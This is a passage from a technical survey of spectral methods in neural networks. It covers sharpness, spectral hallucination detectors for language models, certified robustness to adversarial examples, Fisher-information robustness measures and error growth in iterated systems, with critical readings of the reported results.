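Ordinary sharpness is a sound measure of fragility to weight changes of a fixed length, even though it can't rank these two solutions by how well they generalise. The sharper solution is more fragile to such changes, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 is unstable there because that step size allows a sharpness of at most 40.

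The heavy-tailed exponent passes the rescaling test, because multiplying a layer by a constant multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor and doesn't change the shape of the tail. The combined score $\hat\alpha$ fails the test, as an example with two successive layers that have exponents 3 and 2 shows. Multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 changes the base-10 logarithms of their largest eigenvalues by $+2$ and $-2$. The score then rises by $3 \times 2 - 2 \times 2 = 2$, even though the network still computes the same function.

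### Adaptive sharpness in large tests

Removing the dependence on scale doesn't guarantee that adaptive sharpness predicts accuracy, though early evidence was encouraging. For *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image networks and compared over 40 measures. Sharpness measures that accounted for the size of the weights were among the best predictors, while many measures based on norms did badly.

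*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), a later and less favourable study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, tested several forms of adaptive sharpness, mostly on transformers. The team trained some networks from scratch on images and fine-tuned others, including the language model BERT. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated instead with training settings such as the step size, which helped accuracy in some experiments and hurt it in others. In several cases the sharper networks did better on data unlike the training data.

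Sharpness should be linked to the step size $\eta$, because full-batch training tends to hold sharpness near $2/\eta$. A finished network's sharpness therefore partly reflects its training procedure. Like the exponent, sharpness may help compare runs of the same design, but a low value is weak evidence that an unfamiliar model is good.

### An attention map as a graph

Weight spectra are the same for every question, so flagging a particular wrong answer requires a matrix that changes with the input. One option is the attention map, whose entry $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. One can treat the map as a graph with tokens as nodes and attention weights as link strengths.

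In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (EMNLP, November 2025), Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues use this graph in a method called LapEigvals to detect hallucinations, which in their experiments means incorrect answers. They suspected that hallucinations come with bottlenecks in the flow of information, which a graph's Laplacian can reveal. The Laplacian is $L = D - A$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of node totals and $A$ is the matrix of link strengths. In their version, $D$ holds the average attention that each token receives from itself and later tokens.

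A language model's tokens can't attend to later ones, so $A$ and $L$ have only zeros above the diagonal. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are its diagonal entries. For token $i$ of $T$,

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} a_{ui} - a_{ii}.$$

Take three tokens with the attention map

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first token receives 1, 0.6 and 0.5, which average 0.7. Subtracting the 1 that it gives itself leaves $-0.3$. The other two eigenvalues are $-0.1$ and 0. LapEigvals then proceeds as follows:

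1. Sort the eigenvalues for each attention head in each layer and keep the largest $k$, between 5 and 100.
2. Join them into one long list and compress it to 512 numbers.
3. Train a logistic regression on answers already labelled right or wrong.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the labels. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random wrong answer higher than a random right one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

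| Model | CoQA | HaluEval | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.830 | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.791 | 0.889 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.812 | 0.828 | 0.693 | 0.757 | 0.832 | 0.787 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.821 | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.795 | 0.872 | 0.777 |

Much of this signal can be obtained without a graph. A classifier that used the eigenvalues of $A$ itself, which are just each token's attention weight on itself, scored only 0.03 lower on average. Labels made a larger difference. An earlier score based on the determinants of attention maps reached between 0.49 and 0.59 without labels, while the same quantities reached between 0.69 and 0.85 in a trained classifier.

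The classifier must also suit the model and the questions. Its scores fell when Binkowski and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, most of all with TruthfulQA. A classifier built for one model also can't be used on another with a different number of heads or layers.

### Three other detectors

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses activations instead of attention. It joins the activations from several layers into one vector per token and stacks the vectors for the most recent tokens into a matrix. It then computes the matrix's covariance spectrum and extracts the leading eigenvalues, the gaps between them, the entropy and the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law. A small recurrent network takes these values as input while the model generates its answer, so it can flag a problem before the answer is complete.

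Free-energy signatures, from June 2026, use more of the attention spectrum. Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, averages the attention heads in each layer and replaces $A$ with $(A + A^\top)/2$, which makes the graph undirected. The eigenvalues of its Laplacian then play the part of energy levels in physics:

$$F(\beta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_k e^{-\beta\lambda_k}$$

This free energy emphasises the smallest eigenvalues when $\beta$ is large and averages over all of them when $\beta$ is small. Khazem computes it and two related quantities at 20 values of $\beta$, then adds 30 numbers that describe how the eigenvalues are spaced, giving a logistic regression 90 features per layer.

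Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, published in February 2026, applies a similar undirected graph to tool calls, the commands with which an AI agent operates other software. A hallucinated call might name a function that doesn't exist or contain a wrong value. Noël computes four measures for each layer:

- the second-smallest Laplacian eigenvalue, which is low when the graph nearly falls apart into separate pieces
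- smoothness, which is high when strongly linked tokens have similar activations
- the share of the activations' energy in the upper half of the graph's spectrum
- the entropy of that energy across the spectrum.

| Method | Models | Test material | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LapEigvals | Three, with 3 to 8 billion parameters | Six question-answering datasets | 0.69 to 0.89 |
| EigenTrack | Seven, with 1 to 7 billion | Questions about HaluEval passages | 0.82 to 0.94 |
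| Free-energy signatures | Six, with 7 to 14 billion | Four question-answering and two mathematics datasets | 0.76 on average |
| Tool-call measures | Three, with 0.5 to 8 billion | 1,000 general tool calls per model | 0.85 to 0.90 |

These scores aren't comparable across methods, because the tasks and labels differ. EigenTrack's labels are the most artificial. Ettori and colleagues obtained hallucinated answers by asking a model an unrelated question about a passage, and they treated answers to the proper question as factual. A classifier could do well on this test by detecting that the question and the passage don't match.

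Khazem ran several methods on the same answers. Free-energy signatures averaged 0.763, a set of four measures similar to Noël's averaged 0.739, and LapEigvals averaged 0.698. Khazem describes LapEigvals as using an undirected graph, but the original does not use one, so the baseline may differ from the published method.

Another of Khazem's results needs checking before anyone relies on it. A classifier trained on Llama-3-8B scored higher on five other models than classifiers typically scored on the models that they were trained for:

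| Dataset | Average with a classifier for each model | Average on five new models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.750 | 0.846 |
| HaluEval | 0.860 | 0.824 |
| TriviaQA | 0.790 | 0.838 |
| NQ-Open | 0.775 | 0.824 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.720 | 0.827 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.683 | 0.840 |

One would expect the opposite, since a change of model normally makes a classifier's job harder.

Khazem also tried a score that needs no training. It measures how far the eigenvalue spacing is from that of a random symmetric matrix, in which neighbouring eigenvalues tend not to be close together. This averaged 0.71. Wrong answers deviated more than right ones on the four question-answering datasets but less on both mathematics datasets, so a user still needs some labelled answers to know whether a large deviation indicates a right or wrong answer.

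### A high catch rate with many false alarms

Noël's main result is that a single measure, smoothness in layer 26, detected 98.2% of the hallucinated tool calls from Llama 3.1 8B. The model made 1,000 calls, of which 217 were hallucinated. The number of calls flagged can be calculated from these figures and the reported precision, the share of flagged calls that were hallucinated.

| Rule | Hallucinations caught | Calls flagged | Precision |
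|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every call | 217 | 1,000 | 21.7% |
| Smoothness in one layer | 213 | About 900 | 23.6% |
| Five measures, chosen to catch the most | 212 | About 620 | 34.0% |
| Five measures, chosen for the best AUROC | 171 | About 350 | 48.9% |

The single measure flagged about 88% of the valid calls, and its AUROC was 0.541, close to guessing. This is poor support for Noël's claim that Llama's hallucinations are "spectrally catastrophic". The five-measure rules contain useful information. The rule for Mistral 7B had the best result on general calls, with an AUROC of 0.900. It caught 82.1% of hallucinations, and 60.5% of its alarms were correct.

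On finance calls, three measures caught 86.1% of Llama's hallucinations with 81.0% precision. Flagging every call would have given 61.3% precision, because that is the share of calls that were hallucinated.

Noël calls the method training-free because it fits no classifier, but it still needs labelled calls to choose the layers, measures and thresholds. Noël recommends 50 to 100 labelled calls for each deployment and warns that thresholds don't carry over to other models or to very different tools.

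### Answer length and the direction of attention

A detector may also pick up something as trivial as answer length. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) reports that length alone gave an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on the medical dataset MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. The models processed answers supplied with each dataset. In HaluEval, almost all the short answers are correct and almost all the long ones are wrong.

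They then compared only answers of similar length and removed any remaining linear effect of length, which lowered some scores by as much as 0.28. Their best spectral measures of attention still scored between 0.62 and 0.84, so length doesn't fully explain the scores. A simplified EigenTrack, with a linear classifier in place of the recurrent network, reached only 0.63 on HaluEval with GPT-2 and did little better than chance on the other datasets for most models.

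This problem may affect LapEigvals less, because Binkowski and colleagues had the models write their own answers. Even so, a detection score on HaluEval means little without the score from length alone for comparison.

Dahlem and colleagues also raise a mathematical objection. Many spectral measures give the same result for a matrix and its transpose, so they can't tell which way information flows. Consider

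$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In $M$ the second token reads from the first, and $M^\top$ reverses the direction. Both matrices have singular values 1 and 0 and the same symmetric part, $(M + M^\top)/2$, so no function of the singular values, or of the eigenvalues of the symmetric part, can distinguish them.

The objection applies to the undirected graphs of Khazem and Noël. Dahlem and colleagues extend it to LapEigvals, but the published LapEigvals formula keeps the direction of attention. Transposing the three-token map above changes its Laplacian eigenvalues from $-0.3$, $-0.1$ and 0 to 0, 0.1 and 0.03.

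Symmetrizing the attention map also matters less for language models than it may seem. Tokens can't read from later ones, so the reversed map can't occur. Doubling the entries of $(A + A^\top)/2$ below the diagonal and setting those above it to zero recovers $A$ exactly. Keeping only the eigenvalues loses more important information. Suppose two tokens attend only to themselves and a third attends to one of them. The undirected graph has the same eigenvalues whichever one the third attends to, even if only one of them holds the relevant fact.

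Dahlem and colleagues tested whether it helps to add a measure of asymmetry, which records how far a map is from symmetric but not which way it points. On its own, the measure mostly scored between 0.53 and 0.63. Adding it to the symmetric measures gave a clear improvement in 5 of 15 comparisons, and the average gain was 0.012. So far, there is little sign that ignoring direction makes these detectors much less accurate.

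A bigger practical problem is that the relationship between the scores and wrong answers changed sign between datasets. Wrong answers tended to occur with attention squeezed through a bottleneck in HaluEval, but with attention spread too widely in MedHallu. Dahlem and colleagues used the labels to choose the sign for each score, so their figures show how much signal exists, and a detector with a fixed sign could do worse.

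### Wrong answers and fragile answers

LapEigvals, EigenTrack, free-energy signatures and the tool-call measures all detect error, but the researchers did not alter the questions to see how easily the answers would change. Error is different from fragility, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it however the question is worded, and a correct answer may change after a tiny edit to the prompt.

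Some of the papers report a kind of stability in the detector, but this doesn't limit how much the model's answer can change. LapEigvals scored between 0.88 and 0.90 with four different prompts. Khazem proves that if the Laplacian changes by at most $\varepsilon$ in spectral norm, the free energy also changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

A study of speech recognition comes closer to measuring fragility. In *From Dispersion to Attraction*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) disturbed recordings by stretching them to 3.5 times their length, mixing in several speakers, or adding noise as loud as the speech. They compared the activations of OpenAI's Whisper models on 5,559 pairs of clean and disturbed recordings, keeping only cases with a word error rate above 50%. The table shows the change in effective rank, computed from the top 50 singular values.

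| Whisper model | Attention to the audio | Attention to the text so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 39 million parameters | −12.0% | −0.1% |
| Small, 244 million | −13.4% | +0.4% |
| Large-v3-turbo, 809 million | −4.7% | −2.3% |

Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that smaller models rely too little on the audio, while the large one relies too heavily on its own earlier text. The evidence about the large model is thin, because with the top 10 singular values instead of 50, the effective rank of its attention to text rose by 0.04%.

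Because the comparison included only the disturbed recordings that the model got wrong, it also can't separate the effect of failing from the effect of noisy audio. Disturbed recordings that the model transcribed correctly might show the same drop in rank. Testing for fragility would mean raising each disturbance in steps, noting the level at which each transcript fails, and checking whether the spectrum of the clean recording predicts that level.

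## Bounding sensitivity to changed inputs

Adversarial attacks produce slightly altered inputs called adversarial examples. In an example from the University of Iowa (2026), researchers altered the pixels of a panda photograph and the network labelled it a bubble, although people could still see the panda. Spectral norms can help estimate how much an input must change before the network's answer changes. Under the right conditions, they can also be used to prove that no change smaller than the estimate will alter the answer.

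### From a derivative to a guarantee

Let $J$ be the Jacobian of a classifier's scores at some input. An input change of length $r$ moves the scores by at most about $\|J\|_2\,r$, and it moves them that far when it points along the top right singular vector. The answer flips when the gap $m$ between the top two scores closes. If the scores move by a total length $s$, the gap shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,s$, because the top score can fall by $s/\sqrt{2}$ while the runner-up rises by the same amount. The spectral stress is therefore

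$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\|J\|_2\,r}{m}.$$

This is a first-order forecast, because $J$ describes the network's behaviour only very close to the input. A guarantee needs a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that no input change of length $r$, starting anywhere, moves the output by more than $Lr$. If the gap is 2 and can change by at most 10 per unit of input, no change smaller than 0.2 can flip the answer. If 10 instead bounds the change in the whole vector of scores per unit of input, the safe distance is $2/(10\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.14. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call this distance a certificate in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Once $L$ is known, computing the certificate takes one forward pass.

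The two approaches can differ widely, as they do for a one-input classifier whose answer is the sign of $g(x) = \tanh(50x)$. At $x = 0.1$, $g$ is 0.9999 and its slope is only 0.009, because the tanh unit has saturated.

| Method | Distance needed to flip the answer |
|---|---|
| Slope at the input | 110 |
| Lipschitz constant of 50 | At least 0.02 |
| True distance | 0.1 |

The certificate underestimates the distance fivefold, which is safe, but the slope overestimates it 1,100-fold. A small Jacobian may therefore mean only that the input is on a flat stretch next to a steep one.

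A large gap can mislead in the same way. Brau and colleagues show a ResNet-56 image classifier whose gap fell from 10.2 to zero within an input distance of about 0.07, an average of roughly 146 per unit. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified distance of 0.24.

A certificate can also apply to a wrong answer, so the usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a network's answer is both correct and certified at a stated distance.

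### Why multiplying layer norms is safe but loose

The hard part is finding $L$. Multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives a valid upper bound, since ReLU activations never stretch a disturbance, but the bound can be far too high. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ each have a spectral norm of 10, so the bound for the two layers together is 100. But $BA$ is the identity matrix, with a norm of 1, because the second layer shrinks the direction that the first one stretches. For a gap of 2 between the top two class scores, using the bound instead of the true norm reduces the certified radius from 1.41 to 0.014. The error compounds with depth, so overestimating the gain by 50% at each of 20 layers makes the bound about 3,300 times too large.

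Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. All their singular values equal 1, so they preserve the length of every vector and the product of their norms is exact.

Attention layers are harder to bound because standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. The scores multiply the input by itself, so the derivative can grow without limit as the input grows. Replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance gives a finite constant, but the bound grows with sequence length. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified against input changes comparable in size to those certified for convolutional networks.

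### What tighter bounds cost

One could instead check exactly whether any change to the input within a given distance changes the answer. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so exact checks are impractical for networks of useful size. Faster methods solve a relaxed version of the problem and give looser bounds.

Another option is to bound the layers jointly. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reduced the bound for a CIFAR-10 network this way from 35.45 to 13.58, which makes the certificate 2.6 times as large for the same gap. One of the competing methods was infeasible for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

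According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), the best certified results for changes measured by Euclidean length come from randomised smoothing and from networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote. If the top two classes win shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the votes, the certified distance is

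$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 90% and 10%, this is 0.64. The method works with any classifier, but each answer takes many forward passes, and the guarantee holds only with high probability because the shares are estimates.

Networks with a built-in bound give a guarantee that holds with certainty after a single run, but they require extra computation during training. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep every weight matrix orthogonal by multiplying it at each training step by another matrix that is very nearly orthogonal, then correcting the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They mix information between neighbouring pixels by shifting features sideways, which preserves length just as orthogonal matrices do. These methods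 let them train models with up to 2 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 41.0% | – | – | 22.4% |

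The two CIFAR models were also trained on artificially generated images. Distances are measured on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so a change of length 0.14, spread evenly, alters each by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. Training for larger distances lowers ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, training for a distance of 1 instead of 0.14 lowered it by 16 points. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy.

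The software can also undermine the guarantee. Stopping power iteration early underestimates the spectral norm, which makes the certified distance too large. If the estimate is 5% low in each of ten layers, the certified distance is 67% too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of one published certifier that found similar, exploitable errors, including a model certified on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a distance where attacks succeeded too often for all the certificates to be valid. Methods that approach the norm from above avoid the early-stopping problem, though rounding errors still need checking.

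### Weighting sensitivity by confidence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose the spectral norm of the input Fisher matrix as a measure of robustness that takes the classifier's confidence into account. For a classifier that turns its scores into probabilities $p$ with a softmax,

$$F = J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J, \qquad \|F\|_2 \le 2\max_k p_k(1-p_k)\,\|J\|_2^2.$$

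The paper's main text leaves out the factor of 2, but its appendix includes it. The bound fails without this factor. For example, with two equally likely classes, the largest eigenvalue of the middle matrix is 0.5, while $p_k(1-p_k)$ is only 0.25.

The Fisher matrix of a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 rows, but its rank can't exceed the number of classes. For a ten-class problem, its largest eigenvalue can therefore be computed from a 10 × 10 matrix. Zhang and colleagues average $\|F\|_2$ over a set of images (lower is better) and separately average $1/\|F\|_2$ (higher is better).

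They also bound $\|J\|_2$ for four common architectures. In the table, $w$ and $u$ are spectral norms of weight matrices, $h$ is the number of attention heads, $v_l$ is the largest norm of any head's value matrix in layer $l$, and $o_l$ is the norm of that layer's output matrix.

| Architecture | Upper bound on the Jacobian norm |
|---|---|
| VGG | $\prod_l w_l$ |
| ResNet | $\tfrac{1}{2}\,w_0\,u\prod_l (1 + w_{l,1}w_{l,2})$ |
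| DenseNet | $w_L\prod_{l<L}(1 + w_l)$ |
| Vision transformer | $\prod_l (1 + \sqrt{h}\,v_l o_l + w_{l,1}w_{l,2})$ |

Each "1 +" comes from a connection that carries the signal past a layer. From these formulas and typical depths, Zhang and colleagues predict that DenseNet121 is the least robust, followed by VGG16, ResNet18 and the transformer ViT-B-16. But the true values need not follow the same order as their upper bounds, especially when the bounds are this loose. For the transformer bound, they also mistakenly assume that an attention map has a spectral norm of 1 because none of its eigenvalues exceeds 1, which doesn't follow for a matrix that isn't symmetric. If all $n$ tokens attend only to the same one, the norm is $\sqrt{n}$, which is 14 for an image cut into 196 patches.

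The CIFAR-10 experiments compared the Fisher measures with four baselines. The first was the gradient norm at the input. The second, CLEVER, takes the largest gradient norm among 100 nearby points. The other two were the success rates of the PGD and CW attacks. PGD repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, within a fixed limit per pixel, and CW searches for a small change that flips the answer. All four networks had already been trained on CW attacks.

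| Network | Mean Fisher norm | Mean reciprocal | Gradient norm | CLEVER | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.2 | 0.47 | 2.93 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 0.29 | 1.99 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 0.07 | 1.11 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

VGG16 was the most robust by every measure, contrary to the prediction. The mean Fisher norm ranked the networks in the same order as the gradient norm and CLEVER, and the mean reciprocal ranked them in the same order as CW. Neither order matched PGD's. Four networks have only 24 possible orders, so one matching order is weak evidence.

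The paper claims a strong correlation between the Fisher norm and adversarial vulnerability. However, its correlation coefficients, between 0.80 and 0.90, compare the reciprocal Fisher norm with a Lipschitz-based measure on individual images. Both measures are computed from the same derivatives, so they should agree. Across datasets, the Fisher norm matched attack success less well. ResNet18 had a mean Fisher norm of 5.95 on medical images and 1.11 on ImageNet, but the CW attack succeeded on 37% of the medical images and 95% of the ImageNet ones.

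In another test, training a ResNet18 on CW attacks cut its mean Fisher norm by 66% and lowered CW's success rate from 94% to 30%, but PGD attacks still succeeded 87% of the time. Training can therefore greatly reduce a network's Fisher norm and still leave it seriously vulnerable to a different attack.

Saturation is a problem here too. On MNIST, the mean Fisher norm was 0.01 and neither attack succeeded on more than 2% of images. The network may have been robust, but both attacks follow gradients, so they can also fail on a fragile network whose gradients vanish. An attack that doesn't use gradients would be a better check. The mean reciprocal is especially sensitive to saturation. For example, three images with Fisher norms of 1, 1 and 0.0001 have a mean reciprocal of 3,334.

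On ResNet18, the measure also took about three times as long as either attack. A version that needs only the network's outputs was faster there, but it probes random directions and mostly misses the worst one. On the medical images, it gave 0.0056 instead of 5.95.

### Fragility in high dimension

Some sensitivity is unavoidable, because inputs from different classes may lie close together. In *Towards unlocking the mystery of adversarial fragility of neural networks*, Gao, Mudumbai and colleagues (2024) ask how much worse a network can be than the best possible classifier. Their basic case has $d$ training points in $d$ dimensions, each in its own class, with coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution. With high probability, any two points are at least about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. A classifier that picks the nearest training point therefore withstands any change shorter than about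 half that distance, $\sqrt{d/2}$.

Now take a network with linear layers that fits the data exactly, giving each training point a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other. It is much easier to fool:

1. The weights for a class must give zero on the other $d-1$ points, so they must be perpendicular to all of them.
2. In $d$ dimensions, that leaves a single direction.
3. The class's own point has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, but its component along that direction is typically about 1.
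4. An attacker can therefore remove the class's score with a change of about that size, and a second small change raises a rival's score.

Gao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a change of bounded size is enough to alter the network's classification, however large $d$ is. The network's robustness can thus fall to about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the best possible. In the simplest version of their result, the bound on the change averages about 2.9. With $d = 3{,}072$, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the nearest-point classifier withstands changes of up to about 39.

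If the columns of $X$ are the training points, an exact linear fit has Jacobian $X^{-1}$, whose spectral norm is one over the smallest singular value of $X$. This singular value is close to zero when $X$ is a large square random matrix, so fitting the data exactly makes the Jacobian norm large.

The assumptions are restrictive, since real images aren't Gaussian noise and a real dataset has many examples per class and far fewer classes than pixels. The paper also treats nonlinear layers and a problem with two classes of $2^{d-1}$ points each, but it still assumes data and weights of a special form. A later version, *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Networks* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reports a close match with trained networks, including some for ImageNet.

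"Feature compression" means that a network bases its decision on only a few of the available features, so an attacker needs to change only those. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) proposed the idea earlier in more general terms. In related work, *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey et al., 2026) found that networks with structured compressibility tend to be less robust, even after training on adversarial examples.

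The theorems show that compression is sufficient in certain cases, but they don't rule out other causes, so they don't establish it as the root cause. Rival explanations include decision boundaries that curve sharply or pass close to the data. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that adversarial examples can arise in systems without large Jacobian norms. A low norm is therefore not enough to prevent them; it has to be low compared with the gap between the scores.

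### Penalising a pattern of near-errors

A spectral norm can also summarise which answers a model is close to confusing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FragileFlow*, build such a matrix for tasks with a fixed set of $K$ options. They disturb the inputs, then record in entry $M_{ij}$ the average probability that the model gives to wrong option $i$ when the right one is $j$. Each example has a weight

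$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\gamma - \Delta)/\kappa}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the right option's lead over its best rival, $\gamma$ is a safety margin and $\kappa$ sets how sharp the cut-off is. The weight is near 1 for wrong answers and narrow successes, and near 0 for safe ones.

The largest singular value of $M$ is higher when errors concentrate on the same wrong option. Suppose options A and B each leak a probability of 0.3. If both leak it to C, the largest singular value is 0.42. If A leaks to C and B leaks to A, it is 0.30, although the total leakage is the same. FragileFlow adds this singular value to the training loss, along with a penalty on predictions that change when the inputs and weights are disturbed together.

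The method was tested on three language models with up to 7 billion parameters, two multiple-choice datasets and three existing training methods, giving 18 comparisons. The disturbances were typing errors, distracting text and format changes.

| Outcome of adding FragileFlow | Result in 18 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Largest singular value of $M$ | Fell in all 18 |
| Accuracy on the worst class, disturbed inputs | Rose in 16, by 2.7 points on average over all 18 |
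| Accuracy on undisturbed inputs | Never fell by more than 0.33 points |

The gains are fairly consistent, although worst-class accuracy often varies by several points between the three random starts. Because the options differ from question to question, a "class" here is an answer position such as A or B. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reducing a bias toward certain positions.

Li and colleagues report that the spectral penalty alone lowered the singular value in language models, but the larger gain in worst-class accuracy appeared only after they added the second penalty. That penalty requires running the model with perturbed weights during training, and the safety margin has to be set on held-out perturbed examples.

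For the image model CLIP, FragileFlow lowered the singular value under PGD attacks but barely improved worst-class accuracy. It stayed at zero on a dataset of textures and rose from zero to at most 0.33% on photographs of pets.

Li and colleagues also prove a bound on leakage for unseen data:

$$\text{worst leakage} \le \sqrt{K}\,\sigma_{\max}(M) + 2\sqrt{\frac{2K\left(D + 2K\ln 9 + \ln(2/\delta)\right)}{n}}$$

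Here $\sigma_{\max}(M)$ comes from the training sample and averages over random variations of the weights, $D$ measures how far training moved the distribution of weights, and $n$ is the number of examples in the smallest class. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. With four options, 1,000 examples per class and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is 0.82 even if $D$ is zero. A singular value of 0.24, typical of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, adds 0.48, which brings the bound to 1.30. Leakage can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at this scale, and the singular value is best treated as an indicator.

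### Attacks and ordinary shifts

A network's sensitivity to adversarial changes is weak evidence about its sensitivity to ordinary shifts, such as a new camera or a different hospital. An adversarial change is small and chosen to exploit a weakness in a particular network, while an ordinary shift can be much larger but isn't chosen to cause errors.

Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 10 of the 255 steps moves the image a distance of 2.2, about fifteen times the certified distance of 0.14. The certificate doesn't cover this change, though the picture looks almost the same and the network may well classify it correctly. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* proves that adversarial examples, by contrast, can occupy an exponentially small share of the space around an image, in which case ordinary noise would almost never produce one. A further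 small disturbance can even undo the attack.

For small shifts of a known kind, the Jacobian can still be useful if one weights it by the disturbances that actually occur. If these average to zero and have covariance matrix $C$, the mean squared change in the scores is approximately

$$\mathrm{tr}(J C J^\top).$$

Suppose $J$ is the matrix $A$ from the layer example and the inputs vary only along the second coordinate, with variance 1. The mean squared change is 0.01, but a disturbance of length 1 in the worst direction would produce a squared change of 100. An engineer needs the mean to assess sensor noise and the worst case to assess attacks.

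Text needs a different definition of distance, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount. Brau and colleagues describe a method that counts edits instead, and can guarantee with a single forward pass that the answer will stay the same after, for example, one insertion or deletion. This suits typing errors but not paraphrases, which can change most of a sentence while keeping its meaning. For paraphrases, and for large shifts such as from daytime to night-time photographs, measuring accuracy on examples of the new kind is more reliable than extrapolating from a derivative.

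## Checking systems that feed on their own output

A learned weather simulator makes each forecast from the previous one, so it carries its own errors forward. Recurrent networks do much the same with their internal state, and some transformers pass activations through the same layers many times. In such systems, even slight error growth per step matters because it compounds. An error multiplied by 1.02 at each step is 7.2 times as large after 100 steps, while one multiplied by 0.98 shrinks to 0.13 of its original size.

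Most systems also make a fresh error at every step. If each step multiplies the existing error by $a$ and adds a new one of size $\varepsilon$, the total after $k$ steps is

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{a^k - 1}{a - 1}.$$

| Factor per step | A single error of size 1 after 100 steps | A new error of size 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1.02 | 7.2 | 312 |
| 1.05 | 132 | 2,610 |

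With a factor of 0.98, the total never exceeds 50, however long the run. If the same matrix acts at every step, its spectral radius gives the long-run factor, though a non-normal matrix can cause temporary growth first. Because the limit is 1, the stress equals the spectral radius.

### When the matrix changes at every step

In a nonlinear system the Jacobian depends on the current state, so a disturbance meets a different matrix at each step. The eigenvalues of the separate matrices can then be useless. Take

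$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice reduces any disturbance to zero. But if the system alternates between them, $B$ turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 2)$, and $A$ turns that into $(4, 0)$. The disturbance doubles at every step.

The Lyapunov exponent measures growth along the whole path. If $J_1, J_2, \dots$ are the Jacobians that the system passes through, the largest exponent is

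$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t}\ln\left\|J_t \cdots J_2 J_1\right\|_2.$$

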